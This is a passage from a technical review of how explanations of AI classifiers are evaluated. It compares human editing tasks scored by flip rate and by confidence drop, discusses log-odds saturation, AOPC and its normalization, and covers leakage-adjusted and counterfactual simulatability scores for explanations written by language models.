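Participants made about 7.5 edits per review. With that many attempts, the control group's test flip rate of 12.4% implies a $q$ of about 1.8%. To reach the cue-word group's 31.6% with the same $q$, people would need about 21 attempts per review, or one every eight or nine seconds for three minutes. The screen took three seconds to update after each edit unless the participant pressed a key combination, so extra attempts are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But people build on edits that work, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, so fewer than 21 might be enough. Comparing the number of attempts in each group would test this directly.

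Even if the explanation caused the difference, it may only have told people where to search, and they may then have found the flip by trying edits and watching the feedback. This seems to have happened with the logistic regression, where people flipped far more outputs than the control group while they could see the highlights, but hardly more than the control group once the highlights were gone. The benefit of the cue words lasted after the list disappeared, so people had learned something, though it may have been a recipe, such as deleting "Chicago" whenever the model's output is "fake".

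*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people can replicate a process without understanding it. It cites the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in the language by following instructions for arranging the symbols. The paper makes this point about simulation, so the worry applies to predictions as well as edits. A participant who calculates an apartment's price from a formula on the screen is also following instructions.

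A recipe can still be useful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes "functional" understanding, which means only knowing how inputs relate to outputs, and suggests that it might be enough for most users in many situations. A person who knows that deleting "Chicago" makes "fake" less likely can use that fact about the model on new reviews, but may not know when it stops being true. Researchers could test this by checking whether people expect their usual edits to fail on reviews where the listed words have little effect on the model.

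An explanation can also make the search faster without making it more successful. In *Challenge AI's Mind*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write sentences that a sentiment classifier would get wrong. The workers saw the classifier's output and its probability after each attempt and could stop at any time. They earned one cent for taking part and at least five cents for each success. One group started from an empty box, while the other started from a sentence the classifier had already got wrong and also saw LIME highlights on each attempt.

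The group with the extra help took 56.4 seconds per attempt and the other group took 65.4 seconds, but their average success rates were almost identical, at 38.2% and 37.7%. The time saved may have nothing to do with LIME, since editing a sentence is quicker than writing one. If participants had worked for a fixed time instead of stopping when they liked, the faster group could have made more attempts and had more successes without knowing any more about the classifier.

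A difference between groups may not even come from people using the explanation. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave people invented medical records of aliens. In one task, participants learned that one of an alien's measurements had changed and judged whether its risk score would go up or down. This tested prediction, since participants did not choose the changes themselves, but it required the same knowledge of cause and effect as editing does.

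The risk score followed a steady trend in each measurement, with small ripples on top. Some participants saw explanations that described the ripple around each alien, while others saw "robust" explanations, which described the trend and gave the same weights for every alien. After ten training examples, people with robust explanations did best on average, but when all participants were included, the difference was significant only against a group that saw two weights per alien. Each condition in the study had only 7 to 13 people.

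Before the test, participants wrote down their strategies. Some with robust explanations had good strategies that did not rely on the explanations. They had worked out from the training examples which measurements raised the score and which lowered it. Participants in the other groups could have done the same but did so less often. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that the robust explanations were easier to ignore because they never changed, which left people free to study the examples. People may also have absorbed the trend from weights they had seen ten times and then described it as their own discovery. The written strategies don't show which happened, and the study had no group without explanations.

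### One change and no feedback

Bin Rawshan and colleagues prevented trial and error. Their participants could change one feature of each wine or mushroom, once, and did not see whether the change had worked.

The researchers wanted to know whether people understand an AI better from rules or from weights. They trained two simpler models to imitate a small neural network. One was a decision tree, a chain of tests such as whether a wine's alcohol content is above 11%, and the other was a linear model, with a weight for each feature. Both agreed with the network on 90% of the inputs in the study. One group of participants saw the tree, another saw the weights, and a third saw one or the other at random on each trial. The researchers named the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not rely on what they knew about good wine or poisonous mushrooms.

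The final sample of 340 people came from an online recruitment site. The researchers excluded another 300 who failed a short comprehension test, so the results describe people who could understand the display, about half of those screened.

Each participant first made 40 predictions and saw the network's output after each one. They then made 40 edits, each time moving one slider as little as possible to change the output. Forward accuracy is the score for the predictions, and counterfactual accuracy is the score for the edits. They use the same formulas as simulation accuracy and flip rate, but participants had only one attempt at each edit.

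People could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others. With the rules in view, they correctly predicted 78.7% of outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they predicted 63.9% for both. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. For mushrooms, they predicted 65.6% of outputs with the weights in view, fewer than people who could see the rules. For wine, they predicted 72.3% from memory, significantly more than people who had to remember the rules.

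On wine, people given weights flipped 43.6% of outputs and people given rules only 26.8%. On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly. So for wine, the weights, which people remembered better, also led to better edits. People with the rules in view predicted three-quarters of the wine outputs, but this did not make them good at changing those outputs.

The raw scores don't establish Bin Rawshan and colleagues' conclusion that editing is inherently harder than predicting because people have to reason backwards from the output they want. Random guessing would get half of the predictions right, but nobody knows how often randomly moving one slider would flip the network's output. A program could measure this baseline by making random moves. The study also had no group without explanations, so it compares rules with weights but cannot show how much either helped.

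Removing feedback also means that participants must choose the right feature, direction and distance in a single edit. Suppose a participant knows that more alcohol moves a wine towards Type 2. The tree's threshold is 11%, but the network's output for this wine does not change until 11.4%. The participant moves the slider from 10.5% to 11.1% and scores nothing. With live feedback, they would have kept going to 11.4% and scored a flip. A single edit without feedback can therefore miss the partial knowledge that editing tasks are supposed to detect.

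With live feedback and only six sliders, someone who knew nothing about the model could try each slider in turn and would probably find a change that worked. A hotel review can be edited in thousands of ways, and three minutes is too short to try many of them. So a flip made with live feedback is better evidence of understanding when there are many possible edits and little time.

### How people chose their single edits

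Before the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while they worked with the same kinds of explanation. To make predictions, some students multiplied the weights by the values and roughly added up the results. Others ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which features pushed the output in which direction. Students with a tree followed its branches.

To choose an edit, some students calculated how far a feature had to move, and others estimated it from their rough sense of the weights. Students with a tree moved a feature across a threshold, either at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch. Some repeated a change they had made before; one "did the same change of Sulphates as last time". This is an availability heuristic, a shortcut in which people use whatever comes to mind most easily.

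The researchers then built a computer model of a participant, with limited memory and a preference for saving time, and fitted it to each person's answers in the main study. The table gives this model's estimates of how often each editing strategy succeeded when people could see the explanation. The last column for each dataset shows how often the edit would have flipped the prediction of the simple model shown to them, rather than the network's prediction.

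| Strategy | Mushrooms: flips network | Mushrooms: flips simple model | Wine: flips network | Wine: flips simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an earlier change | 32.7% | 43.0% | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| Calculate from the weights | 48.9% | 69.5% | 47.3% | 57.0% |
| Estimate from a rough sense of the weights | 44.9% | 71.4% | 50.3% | 55.8% |
| Cross a threshold in the tree | 49.0% | 69.4% | 33.2% | 61.3% |

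Repeating an earlier change was quick but the least effective of these strategies. It is also the closest to following a recipe, and by the fitted model's estimate it made up about 43% of edits by people who saw rules. These people had no live feedback to show them when a repeated change had failed, so they had no reason to stop and try something else.

These figures are estimates from simulated participants, and nobody observed which strategy a person used on a given trial. Across 12 conditions, the simulated flip rates correlated with the real ones at 0.72 and were typically off by 5.5 points, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

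The gap between the columns is larger. On wine, an edit that crossed a threshold flipped the tree's output 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2%. Many participants may have understood the tree and used it properly, but failed because it was a poor guide to the network near the point where the output changes. The 90% agreement between the tree and the network was measured only on the original inputs. A low flip rate can therefore come from a fault in the explanation, even when people fully understand it.

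### What people say they learn by editing

Interviews and think-aloud studies can show whether people have an idea in mind when they make an edit. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), 11 physicians and three medical students worked with a neural network that sorted single heartbeats on an electrocardiogram (ECG) into four types. They could amplify, dampen, stretch or compress a beat, or part of one, and see how the network's output changed. The display showed the 50 most similar beats in the training data and their types.

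Ten of the 14 participants used the editor to test a hypothesis. One physician thought the network had classified a beat as "ventricular" because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would change the output to "normal". The prediction was correct, and the physician became more confident in the network's original answer. The physician later said that correctly predicting the effect of an edit tended to make a decision feel safer. Another participant said that editing had shown how much the width of a beat affected the network. Others made several small changes to see whether the output was stable, and lost confidence if it switched too easily.

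Stating a prediction before an edit separates testing an idea from trying things at random. But a successful prediction can seem to support mistaken reasoning. The physician who stretched the beat believed that ventricular beats are narrow. Another physician in the study said they should be broad, which is the standard medical view. The first physician was right about what would change the network's output but apparently wrong about the medicine, and the successful test did not reveal the mistake.

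Five participants saw changes they could not interpret. Usually they had expected an edit to move the output towards one of the abnormal types, but it moved towards "normal" instead. The network was trained on few examples of some abnormal types and had not learned to distinguish them well, but participants did not think of this explanation. In a scored editing task, an unexpected change like this could count as a flip. Some participants, especially the students, did not use the editor because they had no hypothesis to test.

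The study did not score what people had learned from editing, but it did record how often they agreed with the network when it was wrong. They agreed 48% of the time when they saw only the similar beats and 50% when they also had the editor. This gives no sign that the editor made people better at spotting mistakes, though the evidence is weak because there were only four wrong outputs per condition.

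The results of an editing task would be easier to interpret if researchers asked participants what they expect each edit to do and scored the first edit separately from the final one. Participants make the first edit without any feedback on that input, so success depends more on what they already know. Later edits show how well they can use feedback. Arora and colleagues already separated first edits from later ones when they studied which words people changed.

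### Which edits should count

Flip rate also depends on which edits are allowed. Requiring edits to preserve meaning, as with the hotel reviews, lowers the flip rate because people can't succeed by simply writing a different review.

The rule can also exclude edits that use knowledge of the model. A participant who has learned that the model associates "bathroom" and "small" with genuine hotel reviews is not allowed to add that the bathroom was small, because that would invent part of the guest's experience. The flip rate therefore measures only the knowledge that people can use within the rules.

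Requiring the smallest possible change stops participants from rewriting the whole input, but it also makes success harder. It keeps edits close to the point where the output should change, and an approximate explanation is most likely to mislead there. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' simulations, edits that went further past the expected threshold succeeded more often. Allowing only one feature to change can make some inputs impossible to flip. One student moved a wine's alcohol content to its minimum and found that, according to the weights, even this was not enough to flip the output. If 20% of the inputs can't be flipped by changing one feature, even a participant with perfect knowledge will score only 80%.

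In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed people handwritten digits and simple drawings that an AI had misclassified, and asked how each image would have to differ for the AI to get it right. People made larger, meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical member of the class, rather than the smallest possible changes. Programs that search for the smallest change often produce unrealistic images, or alter pixels so slightly that people cannot see the difference. A task that favours tiny changes may therefore reward people for finding quirks of the model that nobody could learn from an explanation. If the task allows large changes, people may succeed by drawing a better digit.

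Researchers can avoid unnatural inputs by limiting the edits people can make. A cardiologist helped choose the four ECG transformations so that they would make sense to physicians. However, people cannot test an idea that these transformations don't cover.

With free text, researchers usually have to check the edits afterwards. Besides limiting deletions, Arora and colleagues measured edit distance, the number of words a person must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They removed an edited review if the distance was more than 0.9 times the length of the original. This limit is loose, and edit distance is a poor measure of meaning. Changing "My husband and I" to "We" has a distance of four (one replacement and three deletions), while changing "The staff were rude" to "The staff were friendly" has a distance of one. The rules allow the first change but forbid the second,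 so researchers also have to read the edits.

Human judges can disagree, especially about tone. In Fu and colleagues' study, at least five other people judged the sentiment of each sentence that a worker claimed as a success, and the majority decided. The judges confirmed 183 successes in 555 attempts. Without this check, workers could have claimed success whenever they disagreed with the classifier.

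The flip rate also depends on how researchers count rejected edits. Suppose a group makes 250 edits and flips 60 outputs, a flip rate of 24%. The researchers then reject 20 of the flips for breaking the rules. If they count these as failures, the flip rate is 40/250, or 16%. If they discard them, it is 40/230, or 17.4%. If the 20 rejected edits had instead all failed to flip the output, discarding them would raise the flip rate to 60/230, or 26.1%.

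Discarding rejected edits can also bias the comparison between groups. People without an explanation may rewrite more of the text because they don't know which words matter, so more of their edits would be discarded. Counting every rejected edit as a failure is safer because it keeps all trials in both groups.

### Understanding as several abilities

The dispute over flips depends partly on what "understanding" means. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) treat it as a set of abilities. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts this view, under which a person understands something if and only if they have "one or several understanding-related abilities". These range from recognizing information to designing something with it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction between "comprehension" (knowing that something is so) and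 "enabledness" (knowing how to do something). Both can range from shallow to deep.

Predicting a model's output, explaining it and changing it can be treated as different abilities. Simulation accuracy tests how well people predict the output, while flip rate and confidence drop test how well they can change it. None of the three tests whether people can explain the output, and some people who predict a model well still name the wrong rule.

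On this view, the measures do not have to agree. The cue words could have helped people change BERT's outputs without helping them predict those outputs, and both results could be correct. Likewise, people could use the wine rules to make predictions but had trouble using them to choose an edit. Trial and error is also less of a problem, because users may need to use feedback to find a change that works.

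But the definition is very permissive. If one ability is enough, a person who has memorized a single useful word understands the model, at least a little. Almost any pattern of scores would also fit the theory, since researchers can explain every disagreement between measures by saying that the measures tested different abilities. To make the theory testable, researchers would have to say before a study which ability they expect an explanation to improve, and why.

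Comparing individuals could also help show whether the abilities are separate. If the people who predict best are also the best editors, a single kind of knowledge may explain both scores, even when the group averages show different patterns. If the two scores are unrelated, the case for separate abilities is stronger. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' design suits this comparison well because each person made 40 predictions and 40 edits on the same model. Arora and colleagues' participants also did both tasks, but each had only ten test reviews, so luck would make it hard to tell good editors from poor ones.

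## Flip rate or confidence drop: a threshold against a scale

Flip rate and confidence drop score the same edits in different ways. Flip rate needs only the predicted class, so researchers can use it on a commercial model that hides its probabilities, and a result like "people reversed 30 outputs out of 100" is easy to interpret. But it doesn't count near misses. An edit that lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 51% scores the same as no edit, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% counts as a full success. Under confidence drop, these edits score 44 and 2 percentage points. This measure includes edits that don't flip the prediction, but it relies on the model's probabilities, and a percentage point does not always represent the same amount of change.

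### Nine points near certainty and nine near the boundary

Log-odds make the problem visible. For a probability $p$, they are

$$\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and they equal zero at 50%, where a two-class model changes its answer. In a linear classifier, the log-odds are the weighted sum of the words, so deleting a given word lowers them by a fixed amount. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts, because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities flattens near 0 and 1. This flattening is called saturation.

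| Confidence before and after | Fall in percentage points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 9 | 2.40 |
| 0.60 to 0.51 | 9 | 0.37 |

These edits have the same confidence drop, although the first removed more than six times as much of the model's evidence. An edit that lowers the log-odds by 0.5 reduces the probability from 0.99 to about 0.984 on one review, but from 0.60 to about 0.476 on another, which flips the output. A participant could make this edit with the same knowledge both times and get almost no confidence drop on the first review and a flip on the second.

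The consequences for user studies are inferences from this arithmetic, not published findings. One is that the average confidence drop depends on the model's starting confidence as well as on participants' skill. If half of the reviews start at 0.99 and half at 0.60, making this edit to all of them lowers confidence by an average of 6.5 points, nearly all of it from the second half. If every review starts at 0.99, equally skilled participants average a drop of 0.6 points and flip no predictions. An average of 6.5 points could also come from one large drop and nine edits that had no effect, so researchers should report the spread of the drops as well as the mean.

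Another consequence concerns overconfident models. Suppose two classifiers always predict the same class, but model B's log-odds are three times model A's:

| Edit, in model A's log-odds | Drop in model A | Drop in model B | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.5 | 6.3 points | 0.9 points | no |
| 0.5 to −0.5 | 24.5 points | 63.5 points | yes |

Flip rate is the same for both models, but confidence drop differs. Overconfidence shrinks the drop for an edit that stays far from the boundary and enlarges it for one that crosses it. Switching to log-odds does not make the models comparable, because every drop in model B would be three times as large. If a model is extremely confident, nearly every drop is close to either 0 or 100 points, so the average confidence drop nearly equals the flip rate.

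The hotel-review results fit this reasoning. With BERT, the average confidence drop was between 70% and 79% of the flip rate in every group and phase, so the two measures gave much the same information. With the logistic regression, the ratio ranged from 39% to 98%. The control group for that model flipped more outputs in the test than in training, but its average confidence drop was smaller. Practice should have raised both measures, so a more likely reason is that the test reviews started closer to the decision boundary.

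### Deleting words by program

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, studied automatic forerunners of both measures. A program deleted words from a text in the order of importance given by an attribution. The switching point is the share of the text's words that the program must delete before the predicted class changes, so a low value means that the attribution found words that mattered. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Nguyen took from earlier work on images, averages the fall in confidence over the first $K$ deletions:

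$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\,p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x_{\setminus 1..k})\,\right]\right\rangle$$

Here $c$ is the class that the model first predicted, $x_{\setminus 1..k}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words, and the angle brackets denote an average over texts. Nguyen set $K$ to 10. Each term in the sum is a confidence drop, but a program edits the text instead of a participant.

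The texts were film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts, which they classified as about Christianity or atheism. The table gives results for a neural network. Omission scores each word by deleting only that word, and saliency scores each word by how sensitive the output is to it. The last column for each dataset comes from an experiment with people.

| Source of the ranking | Films: switching point | Films: AOPC | Films: people's accuracy | Posts: switching point | Posts: AOPC | Posts: people's accuracy |
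|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% | 0.008 | 52.2% | 88.8% | 0.011 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 19.7% | 0.213 | 79.8% | 53.3% | 0.128 | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 6.6% | 0.243 | 85.1% | 25.9% | 0.139 | 76.1% |
| Omission | 6.4% | 0.244 | 86.8% | 26.6% | 0.142 | 74.4% |
| Saliency | 6.4% | 0.244 | 85.1% | 22.3% | 0.142 | 79.0% |

A threshold measure can be more sensitive than a scale. On film reviews, giving LIME ten times as many samples cut the switching point to a third but raised AOPC by only 14%, perhaps because AOPC stops after ten words and misses differences further down the ranking.

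Both measures depended strongly on the network's starting confidence. On film reviews, the rank correlation between confidence and switching point was 0.81 to 0.93 for the informative methods, and the correlation between confidence and AOPC was −0.87 to −0.90. For random deletions, the correlations were 0.58 and −0.17. When the network was more confident, the program had to delete more words to flip the output, and the first ten deletions lowered the probability less. Using a scale instead of a threshold therefore does not remove the influence of starting confidence. This influence does little harm when researchers compare attribution methods on the same texts and model, because every method starts from the same confidences.

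### Did the automatic scores predict people's accuracy?

Nguyen then ran a forward simulation test with online workers. They saw a text with 10 or 20 words highlighted, guessed the network's output, and rated how sure they were. Five people judged each explanation, and the test used up to 50 texts for each kind of correct and incorrect output. On the posts, 406 workers made 7,200 judgements, and on the reviews, 445 made 8,100. The highlights stayed visible, and there was no training phase.

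Many of the correlations between the automatic scores and people's accuracy were weak, though Nguyen calls them moderate. For film reviews, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 for AOPC and from −0.08 to −0.28 for the switching point, where a negative correlation is expected. For one group of correctly classified posts, both correlations had the wrong sign. Each explanation had five judges, so accuracy could take only six values, which probably weakened the correlations.

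Starting confidence may also have hidden part of the relationship. People predicted confident outputs more accurately, but confident outputs got worse automatic scores. For the film reviews, Nguyen therefore fitted regressions that included the network's confidence and whether its output was correct. With these held constant, people's accuracy was 3.7 points lower when the switching point was 10 percentage points higher, and 5.4 points higher when the AOPC was 0.1 higher. The regressions explained only 18% and 13% of the variation in people's accuracy.

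A further experiment gives better evidence that the link is causal. Nguyen replaced some of the ten words highlighted by the saliency method with random ones. When eight were replaced, AOPC fell from 0.26 to 0.04 and people's accuracy fell from about 86% to 65%. Large differences in the automatic score can therefore affect readers' accuracy, even though the score is a poor guide to whether any single explanation helps. For example, in one post from the atheism newsgroup, the highlighted words included "thank", "seminary" and "discussions". Deleting a small share of the words changed the network's output, so the explanation had a good switching point. But readers did not know that the network associated these words with Christianity, so they guessed "atheism".

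### Faults in the probabilities

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen to improve calibration, reduced the gap to 4 points. This correction never changes which class comes first, so in a two-class task it leaves flips unchanged but alters every confidence drop. Researchers therefore need to say whether they used raw or corrected probabilities.

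The software that runs a model can introduce another error. Delaunay found that a field labelled "confidence" was not the probability of the top answer, and that its formula changed between versions of the software. For an answer with a probability of 0.896, one version's formula gives 0.632 and the other's gives 0.844. In a two-class task, the newer formula turns a 10-point fall in probability into a 20-point fall in "confidence". Researchers can avoid this error by recording the probabilities directly.

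Delaunay also gives an example of saturation, using a note about a patient with stroke symptoms. The model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. Deleting "droop" from "facial droop" lowered it by 0.7 percentage points, and deleting the irrelevant word "glasses" lowered it by 0.5. The other symptoms were enough to support the answer. A participant watching live feedback might reasonably conclude that neither word mattered. Log-odds would make both numbers larger but keep them in the same order, because both edits start from the same probability. They are more useful for combining edits to inputs that start from different probabilities.

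The choice of scale can also favour one method over another. For six models, Delaunay compared a version of an attribution method computed from probabilities with one computed from log-odds. In the deletion test, each version scored slightly better on its own scale for every model, though the differences were not significant. Researchers should therefore choose the main scale before they see the results.

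### Putting models on the same scale

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) showed that comparisons between models can mislead even without saturation. In one example, two linear models each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both have perfectly correct attributions. Deleting the inputs from most to least important gives an average drop of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second puts most of its weight on one input.

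Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any deletion order could achieve on the same model and input, and to report where the actual score falls between them:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both linear models score 1 after normalization. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one neural network and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be good for the first and poor for the second. Normalizing often changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. Edin and colleagues suspect that flip-based scores have the same weakness, since fewer deletions are needed to flip the prediction of a model that relies on fewer inputs.

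The idea could extend to human editing. A program could search for the largest confidence drop possible under the participants' rules, and researchers could report what share of that drop participants achieved. The program would have to preserve the meaning of the text, which is much harder than trying different orders of deletion.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes another approach. It measures how much corrupting a step of a model's written reasoning weakens its answer, as a proportion of the answer's original lead over the alternative. Applied to a two-class editing task, the same idea would give

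$$\text{share of lead lost} = \frac{\ell(p_{\text{before}}) - \ell(p_{\text{after}})}{\ell(p_{\text{before}})}$$

The fall from 0.99 to 0.90 loses 52% of the lead, the fall from 0.60 to 0.51 loses 90%, and any flip loses more than 100%. Multiplying all of a model's log-odds by three doesn't change the score. But the score becomes very large when the lead is small: an edit that lowers the log-odds by 0.5 on a review that starts at 0.51 scores about 1,250%. Researchers would need to report medians or exclude inputs that start very close to the boundary.

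### Does the choice change the conclusions?

The same dispute has arisen over tests of whether a language model's written explanation mentions what influenced its answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) proposed inserting words into an input and, if the predicted class changes, checking whether the explanation mentions them. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) objected that this test counts a change in a class's probability from 49% to 51% as relevant but ignores a change from 1% to 49%. They proposed correlating mentions of the inserted words with the total shift in the model's probabilities.

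A year later, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models and found that the probabilities added little. A flips-only version of their correlation accounted for 92% of the variance in the original. Near misses were rare, and the result also held for models without instruction tuning, a kind of training that tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1. They now recommend the simpler version for overall scores and keep the probabilities to examine individual cases.

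This is good evidence for counting flips when a program can test 20,000 insertions per dataset. It applies less well to an editing study with 250 edits per group, because people who watch the confidence fall as they edit may produce many more near misses than random insertions do, and the information in those near misses matters more when the study is small.

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) corrupted or removed a model's written reasoning and compared three scores: the fall in the probability of its original answer, the fall in the logarithm of that probability, and whether the answer flipped. The scores mostly agreed, with correlations of at least 0.67. But for one of the four models, a difference between knowledge and reasoning questions disappeared when the researchers counted only flips.

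Their logarithmic score uses log-probability, which can rank falls in confidence differently from log-odds. The fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is 0.10 in log-probability and the fall from 0.60 to 0.51 is 0.16, so the second is larger, whereas in log-odds the first is larger. Log-probability measures the fall relative to the starting probability, which helps when that probability is low, but it does not correct for saturation near 1.

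Researchers still use flip-based tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the 2023 test and notes that an unchanged label provides no information about the explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores models by how often their proposed edits change their own predictions.

### What to report

An editing study can report both measures with almost no extra work, since both come from the same edits. The regression should include starting confidence as a covariate, as in Nguyen's analysis. This is essential for comparisons between classifiers. In the hotel-review study, different groups edited the same sets of reviews, so starting confidence should not have favoured any explanation of the same classifier. Including it could still make the estimates more precise and show whether an explanation helped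 only on reviews near the boundary.

Researchers should give the drop in log-odds beside the drop in percentage points. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so researchers also have to state a limit on how close a probability can get to either. If a model's probability falls from 1 to 0.5, the drop in log-odds is 9.2 when the limit is 0.9999 but only 6.9 when it is 0.999. Delaunay found that moving the limit within this range did not change the ranking of words, but moving it can change an average considerably.

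Measuring the time or number of edits needed for a flip distinguishes a participant who succeeds at once from one who needs nearly three minutes. If a review never flips, researchers should record its time as "more than three minutes" and use survival analysis, which handles such incomplete times. Leaving these reviews out would make a group that flipped only the easiest reviews look fast.

Confidence drop also depends on when the edit ends. Arora and colleagues ended the task as soon as the output flipped, so flipping a review that started at 97% lowered confidence by at least 47 points, while flipping one that started at 55% might lower it by little more than 5.

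Finally, researchers must say whether they score a participant's best edit or the last one. Suppose someone lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 62%, tries another change that raises it to 75%, and runs out of time. The drop is 28 points by the best edit and 15 by the last. Scoring the best edit also inflates the drop through chance. If someone tries seven unrelated changes to the original text, each with a random effect that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3 points, the last will show no drop on average, but the best will show a drop of about 4 points.

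Arora and colleagues displayed both figures on the editing screen, but their paper defines confidence drop only as the average reduction in model confidence. It doesn't specify which figure they used, though this could be checked in the code they link to. The choice of figure doesn't affect their flip rates. It also doesn't affect the drops for reviews that flipped, because the edit that ended the task was also the one with the largest drop. But most test reviews never flipped, and for those the choice could change the confidence drop.

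## Explanations written by language models, and language models in place of participants

A language model can write explanations in ordinary sentences, either of its own answers or of another model's feature scores. Sentences are easier to read than a list of weights, but they make simulation tests harder to design. The text may state the answer that participants are trying to predict. Researchers also have to choose a few test inputs from an unlimited number of possible questions, and their choice affects the score. Many of these studies also use automated simulators in place of people, and a simulator can score well without using the explanation.

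### Leakage and the adjusted score

Suppose a model answers "no" to "Can penguins fly?" and explains, "Penguins cannot fly, so the answer is no." A reader can predict the answer perfectly from this explanation, even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached the answer. Deleting "so the answer is no" doesn't help, because "Penguins cannot fly" still reveals the answer.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that limits the reward for leakage. A simulator predicts the model's output on each item three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the item counts as leaking. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the prediction from both is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $b_i$ be the same for the prediction from the input alone. The score averages the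 gain, $a_i - b_i$, separately over the $n_1$ leaking items and the $n_0$ other items, and then takes the mean of the two averages:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{leaking}}(a_i-b_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{others}}(a_i-b_i)\right]$$

In this invented example, two explanation methods each explain 100 items. Gains are in percentage points.

| | Leaking items | Gain on leaking items | Other items | Gain on other items | Unadjusted gain | Adjusted score |
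|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | +40 | 20 | −10 | +30 | 15 |
| Method B | 20 | +40 | 80 | +10 | +16 | 25 |

Method A has the larger unadjusted gain because its explanations usually reveal the answer. When they don't, they mislead the simulator. Method B has the higher adjusted score.

The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it, since the gain on leaking items still makes up half of the score. If 98 of 100 items leak, the other half of the score depends on only two items. The sorting is also rough, because in a two-class task, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess the output correctly about half the time. About half of all empty explanations would therefore count as leaking.

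### Precision and generality

Another way to limit leakage is to test the explanation on a different question from the one it explains. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) did this for free-text explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation was coherent and its background about Morocco was correct, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

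The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes new questions that the explanation should help with.
3. A reader decides whether the explanation implies an answer to each new question. If it doesn't, the researchers discard the question.
4. The original model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

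Let $C^*$ be the set of questions that remain, $h(x')$ the reader's prediction for question $x'$, and $f(x')$ the model's answer. Precision is the share of predictions that match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}[\,h(x') = f(x')\,]$$

Generality measures how varied the questions are. With $\alpha$ as a measure of the similarity between two questions, such as the proportion of words they share, it is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs:

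$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|\,(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x'\neq x''}\alpha(x',x'')$$

If a reader can predict an answer to six of ten new questions and gets five right, precision is 5/6, or 83%. If all six questions are about pork in Casablanca, they share many words, so generality is low.

Precision is simulation accuracy on the questions that the reader chose to answer. Hase and Bansal made students answer every question because letting readers skip questions favours narrow explanations. Generality only partly makes up for this because it measures how varied the questions are, not how many there are, so two very different questions can score higher than six similar ones. In the study's main yes-or-no task, the explanations implied an answer to 53% to 59% of the questions that language models wrote.

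Precision is also measured without a control condition, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. Chen and colleagues did check that bad explanations lower the score. When they forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

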